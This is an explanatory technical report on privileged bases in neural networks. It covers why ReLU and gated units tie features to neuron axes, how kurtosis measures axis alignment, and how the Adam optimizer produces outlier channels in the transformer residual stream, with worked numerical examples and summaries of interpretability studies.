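# Privileged Bases in Neural Networks, and Whether Efficient Designs Would Remove Them

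## What makes a direction in a network special

A neural network carries information from one layer to the next as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each position in the list is a coordinate axis. A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinate axes that the network's architecture or training process treats differently from arbitrary directions in the same space. The idea comes from interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers inside a network mean. If the axes are arbitrary, there is no more reason to study coordinate 512 of a vector than a random mixture of all the coordinates. A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to study individual coordinates, because one might respond to something a person can name, such as a curved edge in a photograph.

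### The parts of a transformer

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Most weights are in matrices, and most of the network's computation is multiplying an activation vector by a weight matrix to get the next vector.

Most language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that much later interpretability work builds on. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An unembedding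 matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

The *residual stream*, one running vector per token, connects the blocks. Every layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a result back in through another matrix. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

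Inside an MLP, the first matrix maps the residual stream to a wider vector, typically four times as wide. An *elementwise nonlinearity* then acts on each coordinate separately. Examples are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smoother variant. A second matrix maps the result back to the stream's width. The coordinates just after the nonlinearity are the MLP's *neurons*. The coordinates of the residual stream are usually called channels or dimensions instead, for reasons explained below.

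A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) models features as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly that feature is active. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

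In this picture, a feature's direction doesn't have to run along an axis, and if there are more features than dimensions, they can't each have their own axis. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. It works because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, and because most features are rarely active, so two overlapping ones seldom interfere. In one of the toy models, a small ReLU network had two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

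### Rotations that change nothing

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) illustrates an arbitrary basis with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity and so computes $W_2W_1x$. If we apply any rotation $O$ to the hidden vector $W_1x$ and have the second layer undo it, the network computes the same function, because $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x = W_2W_1x$.

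With numbers, take the hidden vector (−5, 5) and a next layer with weights (2, 1). The output is 2 × (−5) + 1 × 5 = −5. Now rotate the hidden space by about 53 degrees, using

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vector becomes (−7, −1), and rotating the weights in the same way gives (0.4, 2.2). The output is 0.4 × (−7) + 2.2 × (−1) = −5, as before. The two rotations cancel for every other input too, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. The first coordinate is −5 in the original network and −7 in the rotated one, but this difference has no effect on the output, and in that sense the coordinates have no meaning.

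This stops working if there is a ReLU between the hidden vector and the next layer. In the original network, ReLU turns (−5, 5) into (0, 5), and the output is 5. A hidden vector of (0, 0) gives an output of 0. In the rotated network, (−5, 5) becomes (−7, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Both vectors now reach the next layer as (0, 0), so they produce the same output whatever weights or constants the later layers use.

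The next layer's weights can cancel some changes to a ReLU layer. If two neurons are swapped, the next layer's weights can be swapped to match, and if one neuron's output is doubled, the weights applied to it can be halved. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which linear changes can be cancelled this way for each nonlinearity. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can be cancelled. ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering. An architecture privileges a set of axes when the only changes later weights can cancel are ones that reorder or stretch those axes without mixing them.

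The restriction matters in practice. Brown and colleagues took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated a layer's values at random just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and the damage was about as bad as if the frozen layers had never been trained. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points do not settle on the same neurons. A privileged basis therefore need not be unique, since many different assignments of content to axes work equally well.

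A transformer contains both situations. The MLP's hidden layer applies an elementwise function, so one can only reorder its neurons and, for some functions, rescale them without changing the network's output. Attention has no such function between its paired matrices, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses this to show that within each attention head one can rotate queries together with keys, or values together with the output matrix, and leave the output unchanged. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it, from the embedding to the unembedding, gets the same rotation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, writes this out as an exact symmetry of the transformer.

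The rotation symmetry is exact only if normalization preserves it. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. The common method, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so it doesn't matter whether the rotation or the division comes first. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each channel by its own learned gain, and *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) points out that unequal gains make the symmetry only approximate. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix beforehand makes the symmetry exact again without changing the function the network computes.

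In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream of a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalization had a single shared gain. The test loss, about 3.02, rose on average by far less than the variation between random seeds.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Talk of a "privileged basis" often slides between three different questions:

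1. Does the architecture distinguish the axes from other directions?
2. Do the features, or the large values, of the trained network actually lie along the axes? This report calls that *basis alignment*.
3. Does a particular interpretability tool need them to?

An architecture can distinguish the axes even when most features don't align with them. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Superposition works against this alignment, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. There may even be pressure to avoid the axes, as *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) notes that activations under an elementwise function may align or *anti*-align with them.

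Still, the architecture does affect which directions match human concepts. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in ResNet-50, an image network, matched a human concept, and found that the number fell as they gradually rotated the axes. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU at the point they measured, although that version had far fewer concept-matching units in any basis.

The residual stream's architecture is nearly rotation-invariant, yet features still align with its axes. The engineer Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers certain channels hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues saw between 20 and 60 such *outlier channels* in a typical layer, out of 1,280. A feature in a random direction would be spread over all the channels, so something must favour the axes. The leading candidate is Adam,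 the standard optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately. The definition of a privileged basis therefore has to include the training process as well as the architecture.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the axes of the residual stream carry meaning, and not just large values, in 12 language models. For each target, such as a channel of a second model or a linguistic property like grammaticality, they found the single most correlated axis in the first model and scored the match on fresh sentences. They then repeated the test after rotating the first model's axes at random. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap is small, but the native axes did better in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they found did much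 better than the native axes, which is why the title says "partially canonical". In the Pythia family of models, the gap was close to zero before training and grew as training went on, which again suggests that it comes more from the training process than from the architecture.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained small transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. A single best-fit rotation was enough to transfer sparse-autoencoder feature dictionaries and steering vectors (directions added to the stream to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another without retraining, so these tools can't depend much on the native axes. McCann's "essentially uniform" rotation and the native-axis advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured are in slight tension, but an advantage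 of 0.02 in correlation would be easy to miss when fitting the whole space.

### Kurtosis as a test of alignment

The usual measure of whether large values lie along the axes is *kurtosis*, a statistic for heavy tails. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and without subtracting the mean, it is

$$K(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power makes the largest coordinates dominate the numerator, and the denominator cancels the vector's overall scale, so the ratio measures how unevenly the vector's length is spread over the axes.

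Take (8, 0, 0, 0). The average fourth power is 4096/4 = 1024, the average square is 64/4 = 16, and 1024/16² = 4. Now rotate the vector so that its length, which is 8, spreads evenly over the axes and it becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The average fourth power is 256, the average square is 16, and the kurtosis is 256/256 = 1. These are the two extremes: $d$ when one coordinate holds everything, 1 when all are equal in size. (The textbook formula subtracts the mean first. Here that would turn (4, 4, 4, 4) into a vector of zeros and leave nothing to measure.)

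Random directions fall in between, with a kurtosis of about 3. One can pick a random direction in a high-dimensional space by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, and rescaling the result. If a network represents many features, each in its own random direction, every coordinate of the total is a sum of Gaussian numbers, which is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis is still 3. For a single random direction in $d$ dimensions, the exact expected kurtosis is $3d/(d+2)$, which is 2 in four dimensions and 2.995 in 1,280.

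Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis for many tokens and took the average. For their model's residual stream, the average was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so only the choice of axes can account for the difference. A high kurtosis therefore implies that the activations are aligned with the axes.

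A kurtosis of 3 is decent evidence that features are not aligned with the axes, but not proof. If each axis in a layer carried exactly one feature, and the strength of each feature followed a Gaussian distribution, alignment would be perfect and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues mention this loophole but think it unlikely to matter much, because features are probably sparse, and sparse features on their own axes would produce heavy tails. A high kurtosis doesn't prove that the axes carry meaningful features either, because one channel with very large values is enough to produce it, whether or not that channel represents anything.

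Papers report different versions of kurtosis, so their values are not directly comparable. *Excess kurtosis* subtracts 3 so that random directions score 0. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) reports excess kurtosis above 100 for a small model trained with Adam, which would be above 103 without the subtraction.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) computes the root mean square of each channel over all inputs, then takes the kurtosis of these values across channels, measured about zero instead of the mean. The minimum is 1, when all channels have the same root mean square, and the maximum is $d$, the number of channels.

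The order of averaging greatly affects the result. Suppose four inputs have activations (8, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8). Each vector lies exactly on an axis and has a kurtosis of 4. But every channel has a root mean square of 4, so the per-channel version returns its minimum of 1. It detects channels that are large on most inputs, but misses features that lie on different axes and activate on different inputs.

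| Version | Same axis on every input (4 channels) | A different axis on each input (4 channels) | Random directions (many channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, as in Elhage and colleagues | 4 | 4 | about 3 |
| Excess, as in Caples and Neuhaus | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| Per channel, as in He and colleagues | 4 | 1 | between 1 and 3 |

The last entry is a range because the value depends on the data. If the activations vary in many directions, a random rotation evens out the channels and the value is close to 1. If one direction dominates on every input, the value approaches 3.

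### Would efficient designs keep the axes?

Outlier channels make *quantization*, the storage of weights or activations in few bits, harder. Those bits have to cover the whole range of values, and a handful of huge channels stretches that range, which leaves less precision for the other channels. He et al. found that changes to the transformer block and the optimizer shrink the outliers a lot without slowing training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A designer who cares only about efficiency therefore has a reason to remove the outliers, and no particular reason to keep a basis that is useful to interpretability researchers.

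The question is whether designs chosen for efficiency, meaning low prediction error for a given amount of computation, would remove the basis alignment that interpretability tools use. Neurons and the residual stream need separate answers. A new optimizer could prevent outlier channels in the residual stream without changing the ReLUs, and a network with a layer that has no elementwise functions could still be trained with Adam, which could still produce outlier channels.

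## How elementwise nonlinearities tie features to neurons

A ReLU layer computes each neuron's output from that neuron's input alone. The layer usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each input before applying the ReLU. With a bias of −2, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes 2, and the input minus 2 after that. A network can use such thresholds to discard weak or accidental evidence for a feature, but this works well only if the neuron represents that feature and little else.

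### Why a feature does better on its own axis

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B, each along its own neuron's axis. A is present with strength 5. B is absent, but interference from other features adds 1 on its axis. The inputs are (5, 1), and with a bias of −2 on each neuron the outputs are (3, 0), which removes the interference. If B is also present with strength 5, the outputs are (3, 3). A's neuron outputs 3 in both cases, so the layer can threshold B without affecting A.

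We now use the 53-degree rotation from the previous section to spread both features over both neurons, and set the biases to zero to keep the numbers simple.

| Features present | Aligned, after ReLU | Rotated, before ReLU | Rotated, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A only | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| B only | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| A and B | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (0, 7) |

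On the aligned axes, the next layer can recover A's strength by reading the first neuron. After the rotation, no choice of weights recovers it in all four cases. The next layer must output 0 when neither feature is present, so it can't add a constant. It must also output 0 when only B is present and the activations are (0, 3), so the second neuron's weight must be 0. But then it also outputs 0 when both features are present and the activations are (0, 7), although A's strength is 5. Without the ReLU, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would recover A exactly in all four cases. With the ReLU, the same weights give 2.4 instead of 0 when only B is present.

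Feature A raises the first neuron's input while feature B lowers it, so B can switch off a neuron that A depends on. A wide layer can spread each feature over many neurons so that some of these errors cancel. Features can therefore share neurons, but with some remaining error.

The tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, causes a different kind of interference. If a feature contributes 1 to a neuron with no other input, the output is 0.76. If another feature already contributes 3, the extra 1 raises the output only from 0.995 to 0.999, which barely affects the next layer.

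This argument assumes that the layer has to apply a nonlinear function to the features. If the rotated layer had a bias of +10 on each neuron, every input in the table would give the ReLU only positive values, which it would pass through unchanged. The next layer could then subtract the 10 and undo the rotation. There is therefore no reason to expect a feature that the layer only passes along to align with an axis.

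The argument also doesn't favour the first axis over the second for A. Neurons can still be reordered but no longer rotated, so two networks could learn exactly the same features and store them in different neurons.

### Gated units

Llama and many other recent language models replace the plain nonlinearity with a gated unit called SwiGLU. It multiplies the input $x$ by two matrices instead of one, and combines the results coordinate by coordinate:

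$$h_i=\mathrm{Swish}(g_i)\,u_i,\qquad g=W_g x,\quad u=W_u x.$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones, so $g_i$ acts as a gate that controls how much of $u_i$ passes through.

Even without Swish, the multiplication alone would be enough to privilege the axes. For example, if $g=u=(5,0)$, the product is (25, 0), and rotating it by 53 degrees gives (15, 20). If we rotate $g$ and $u$ first and then multiply, we get (9, 16). We can still reorder the neurons if we move the rows of both matrices together, and we can rescale each $u_i$ if we adjust the next layer to compensate.

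A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but a gated neuron can output a large positive or negative number while its gate is open. A single gated neuron could therefore represent two features that rarely occur together, one with positive outputs and the other with negative outputs, so the sign of its output matters when interpreting it.

### When features align in toy models

The interference argument favors aligning features with neurons, but superposition works against alignment. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this trade-off by training networks with five hidden ReLU neurons to reproduce ten input features of decreasing importance. Small models like these often get stuck in poor solutions, so for each setting they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. The result depended on how often each feature was present.

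| How often each feature is present | Best network found |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | Each neuron holds one feature |
| 20% to 50% | The three most important features have their own neurons, and the next three share two |
| About 15% | Two neurons hold one feature each, and three neurons share five features |
| 5% to 8% | All five neurons are shared, and together they hold eight features |
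| 4% or less | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

Researchers call a neuron *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. More neurons were polysemantic when the features were rarer. Even in the last row, though, the arrangement of features depends on the neuron axes. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each feature uses a different pair, which is much more orderly than ten arbitrary directions. A layer without the ReLU could rotate that arrangement without affecting its performance.

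An acknowledged weakness of this toy model is that its task is to copy the input, which a ReLU doesn't help with. When the hidden layer was allowed to have biases, the network made them all positive, which kept its neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, as in the +10 example above.

They therefore trained a second model to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the nonlinearity. The standard method with ReLUs is $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Given three features and six neurons, the trained network used this method, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

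With 100 features and only 40 neurons, the outcome again depended on how rare the features were. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons began to mix features slightly, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and some secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest responses come from its main feature, so anyone who looks only at those will think the neuron is closer to monosemantic than it is.

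### Single units against random directions

Researchers disagreed for years about whether real networks show this alignment. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the held-out images that most strongly activated a given unit with those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The two sets of images looked equally coherent. For example, one unit's top digits shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's top digits shared an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and that individual units are not special.

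The test was weak because the images that score highest along any direction have similar activation vectors, so they tend to look alike. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the similarity by eye, and a description containing "or" can fit many digits.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well units matched concepts instead of judging the match by eye. They used images in which people had labelled almost every pixel with concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. There were 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they then divided the area shared by the marked and labelled regions by the total area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts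 its units detected.

"Network Dissection" counted the visual concepts that individual units detected in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Randomly rotating the axes of this 256-unit layer reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less, and the reduction grew with the amount of rotation. Rotation loses no information, so the network could classify just as well from the rotated layer. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the count should have stayed about the same.

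A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and the method can only find concepts that someone has labeled. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In the same study, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the 194 units in that layer that people found interpretable, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. These flaws affect the native and rotated axes alike, so they can't easily explain an 80% drop. The result doesn't identify the cause of the drop, but when Godfrey and colleagues later ran a similar test on ResNet-50, rotation no longer lowered the count once they removed the ReLU.

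### Do separate networks find the same neurons?

Alignment can also be tested without labels, by comparing two networks. If axes are arbitrary, networks that learn similar features should store them along unrelated axes, and rotating one network's activations should not change how well their neurons match. Many standard measures of similarity between networks can't be used for this test, because rotating the activations doesn't change their scores.

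Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, built a measure that does depend on the axes. They record every neuron's responses to the same set of inputs and pair the neurons of the two networks so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, one neuron can divide its match among several partners, but all neurons in the same network carry equal total weight. Without this constraint, every neuron could take its best partner, and a very wide network would look similar to almost any other because it would contain a good match for every neuron.

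They then gradually rotated one network's activations from its native axes to random ones, and the matching score fell steadily. This happened in both early and late layers when the two image classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. It also happened when the networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or were trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The native axes of separately trained networks therefore have something in common that random axes lack.

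Separately trained networks still differ substantially, though. Brown and colleagues also looked for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between such networks, to test whether wider networks would agree more. Making a ResNet20 up to 32 times wider barely changed the correlation between paired neurons, which stayed well below 1. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones did.

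The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams found that the native axes of different networks match better than random rotations do. Brown and colleagues found that this match is still worse than a perfect one, and worse than the match between untrained networks. The starting weights influence which of the many workable sets of neurons a network ends up with. When Brown and colleagues copied just the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, the later layers matched much more closely, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer.

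Language models show a similar mixture. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five models that differed only in their random seeds, over 100 million tokens of text. They found that 1% to 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that a neuron in another model consistently activated on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), again uses rotation as the baseline, and counts a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best match is more than 0.5 higher than it would be after a random rotation of the other model's neurons. This test is demanding, so the remaining neurons could still be better than random directions despite the low percentage.

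### Moving the activation function's axes

The experiments described so far rotate a network after training. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* instead changes which axes the nonlinearity uses during training, then checks whether the activations align with the new axes. This gives the most direct evidence about whether the nonlinearity causes the alignment, because activations should keep clustering along the original coordinates if those were special for some other reason.

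The networks were small autoencoders, trained to reproduce handwritten digits or small photographs after passing them through a middle layer. They applied tanh along a chosen set of directions, most of which did not line up with the coordinate axes, instead of applying it to each coordinate as usual. One network had 24 neurons in the middle layer and 48 such directions. No activation function came directly before the layer under study, so any clustering there had to come from what the preceding weights had learned, rather than from the function squashing the data.

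To measure the clustering, one sweeps a cone around the plane that contains two of the chosen directions and records the fraction of all activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. The cone contains every vector within about 26 degrees of its centre. If activations cluster along the chosen directions, the fraction rises each time the cone passes one of them.

Before training, the fraction was low at every angle. After training, it peaked at the chosen directions, which showed that the activations had aligned with the nonlinearity. The peaks contained around 90% of the dataset in some planes and close to none in others, so the network used some directions heavily and barely used others. The same sweep with random directions showed no such pattern, and with the ordinary coordinate axes it showed only a single small bump.

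With one unusual arrangement of privileged directions, however, the activations consistently avoided those directions and clustered between them. The experiments measure where whole activation vectors lie, which is not quite the same as where features lie. A few hand-picked directions did appear to respond to recognizable things such as sea and sky, but this evidence is preliminary, and all the networks were far smaller than a language model.

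### Most features are still spread out

Elhage and colleagues note that neurons that respond to a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers can estimate how far features are from the axes with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as a candidate feature and can check how many neurons it involves.

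Neel Nanda did this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), using a language model with one layer of 2,048 GELU neurons and a dictionary of 16,384 features. About 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and seemed to mean nothing, so Nanda excluded them. For each remaining feature, he squared its weight on every neuron and calculated what share of the total came from the largest squares.

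About 3.9% of the features were mostly concentrated in one neuron, another 4.0% in roughly two to ten, and the remaining 92.1% were spread over many more. The criteria made it easy for a feature to count as concentrated. A one-neuron feature could have as little as 35% of the total in its top neuron, provided the next nine held under 10%. A feature counted as spread out only if its top ten neurons together held less than 35%.

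Nanda also measured the excess kurtosis of each feature's weights across the neurons. A random direction would score about 0, and a feature on a single neuron would score about 2,045. Almost every feature scored above the random baseline, and the highest reached 1,700. So the neuron axes are privileged even for features that look spread across many neurons.

A feature can be spread across many neurons and still have high kurtosis, because kurtosis is very sensitive to a single large value. For example, a feature might have 10% of its squared weight on one neuron and the other 90% spread at random over the remaining 2,047. Someone who looked only at the top neuron would miss most of the feature, but its excess kurtosis would be about 20, which a random direction in that many dimensions would almost never reach.

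The 92% figure applies to the dictionary's directions, which may not be exactly the features the model uses. Nanda couldn't rule out that SAEs add noise and that the true features involve fewer neurons. But the finding is not limited to one small model. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), a paper on replacing MLP layers with sparser ones, also describes typical SAE features as combinations of "extremely many neurons".

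A newer paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. This is compatible with the 92% figure, which measures something else, because a feature can have small weights on hundreds of neurons while only a few of those neurons matter for a particular output. De Varda and colleagues point out that a privileged axis only has to carry more information about some property than a random direction would, so it doesn't have to be monosemantic.

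### What the alignment depends on

If the interference argument is right, neurons should specialize when the task needs the nonlinearity and not otherwise. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) compares the two cases. When an MLP had to learn a linear function that returned one of its inputs, its neurons all developed in much the same way. When it had to learn a sum of two quadratic functions, the inputs to about 500 neurons came to vary by orders of magnitude more than the inputs to the rest. This specialization is looser than one feature per neuron, but it appeared only for the function that a linear layer can't compute.

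Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the same idea into a theorem. A ReLU puts a kink in a layer's output at the point where a neuron's input crosses zero. A later invertible linear map can rescale the neurons' outputs or mix them together, but it can't remove the kink. Suppose that invertible linear maps relate two networks' activations both before and after their ReLUs. Their kinks must then occur on the same inputs, and since each kink comes from one neuron, the neurons must match one to one, apart from order and scale.

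The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that the data push the neuron's input across zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and every network of that design needs at least 600 of them to solve the task, then at least 60% of the neurons must match. Harder tasks use more neurons and so require more of them to match. The assumption that the two networks already match up to a linear map is strong, although Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate matches. The poor agreement that Brown and colleagues measured suggests that wide image classifiers are far from meeting this assumption.

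The structure of the data also matters. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on regression problems whose inputs fell into clusters, and many neurons each came to respond mainly to one cluster. The paper also proves that this ability to specialize lets an MLP learn from less data than methods that have to find a single description for all the inputs. Whether this carries over to language is an open question. If it does, that would be some reason to keep specialized neurons in efficient designs.

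The choice of optimizer can't be the whole explanation. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the parameters rotates its updates in the same way. Brown and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train the network that further training could not repair after its layers were rotated. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* also trained its networks with gradient descent, adding momentum, and started from random weights that favoured no direction, so only the activation function could favour particular axes. Adam may well strengthen the alignment of features with neurons, because it rescales each weight's update separately, including in MLPs. But replacing Adam would leave the ReLU in place, and the ReLU would still cause the interference that favours keeping features on separate neurons.

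## How the Adam optimizer singles out channels of the residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so the interference argument can't explain why anything in it would line up with a channel. In a stream with 1,280 channels, a feature that points in a random direction puts about 1/√1280, or 1/36, of its length on each channel, so even a very strong feature should be hard to spot in any single channel.

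But real models have outlier channels, with values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered them in *LLM.int8()* while trying to run large language models in 8-bit arithmetic. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6. At 6.7 billion parameters, a single sequence of text produced about 150,000 outliers, concentrated in 6 channels. Setting those channels to zero raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

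The leading suspect, as the first section noted, is the Adam optimizer.

### Adam's step depends on the axes

Training moves a network's parameters against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its slope. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of its squared gradient:

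$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. The hats mark a correction made because both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. The squaring, the square root and the division act on each parameter separately.

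On the first step, the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so Adam divides each slope by its own size and moves every parameter by the same distance $\alpha$. For a gradient of (3, 1), ignoring $\alpha$ and the minus sign, SGD steps along (3, 1) and Adam steps along (1, 1).

Adam takes a different step if the same calculation is done in axes turned by 45 degrees, where the gradient's coordinates are (2.83, −1.41). Adam reduces both to size 1, giving (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. It therefore steps along (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), although the loss and the starting point are the same. SGD steps along (2.83, −1.41) in the turned axes, which is (3, 1) in the original axes, so the choice of axes doesn't change its step.

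Suppose the two parameters are the weights that carry one neuron's output to two channels of the residual stream. The gradient is then a direction in the stream, and Adam replaces it with another that depends on the directions of the channels. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in transformers. Two models that differ only by a rotation, and so compute the same function, begin to diverge on Adam's first step.

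*Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves that SGD gives the same result in every set of perpendicular axes, even with momentum (a running average of past gradients), weight decay and a cap on the length of the gradient. According to the same paper, Adam also loses its dependence on the axes when the gradients are far smaller than $\epsilon$, because the denominator in its update is then nearly the same for every parameter. For example, with a gradient of (3, 1), an $\epsilon$ of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1, Adam's first step is about (0.003, 0.001), which has almost the same direction as the gradient.

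### Anthropic's process of elimination

None of this shows that Adam produces the outliers. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first tested other explanations on their 200-million-parameter model, which had 20 to 60 outlier channels in a typical layer.

The researchers first suspected that LayerNorm, the model's normalization step, was singling out channels. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each channel its own gain, and both operations depend on the axes. They trained a model that skipped the subtraction and used one gain for all channels. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

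Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a network might do better if it kept large and small features in separate channels. If so, rotating a trained model should damage it, but the rotation described in the first section barely changed the loss.

Precision could still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with random rotations built in. The "shared rotation" model applied the same fixed rotation to everything a layer wrote to the stream and reversed it whenever a layer read from the stream, so the layers all worked in one set of axes and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

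Both models reached the same loss as the original, apart from small differences in roughly the first billion tokens of training. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both, the value for random directions. But Elhage and colleagues found that the shared-rotation model's activations were about as heavy-tailed as the original's when measured in the axes of its layers. The large values were aligned with the weights' axes rather than the stream's. In the independent-rotations model, the activations had only slightly heavy tails in the layers' axes, mostly in early layers.

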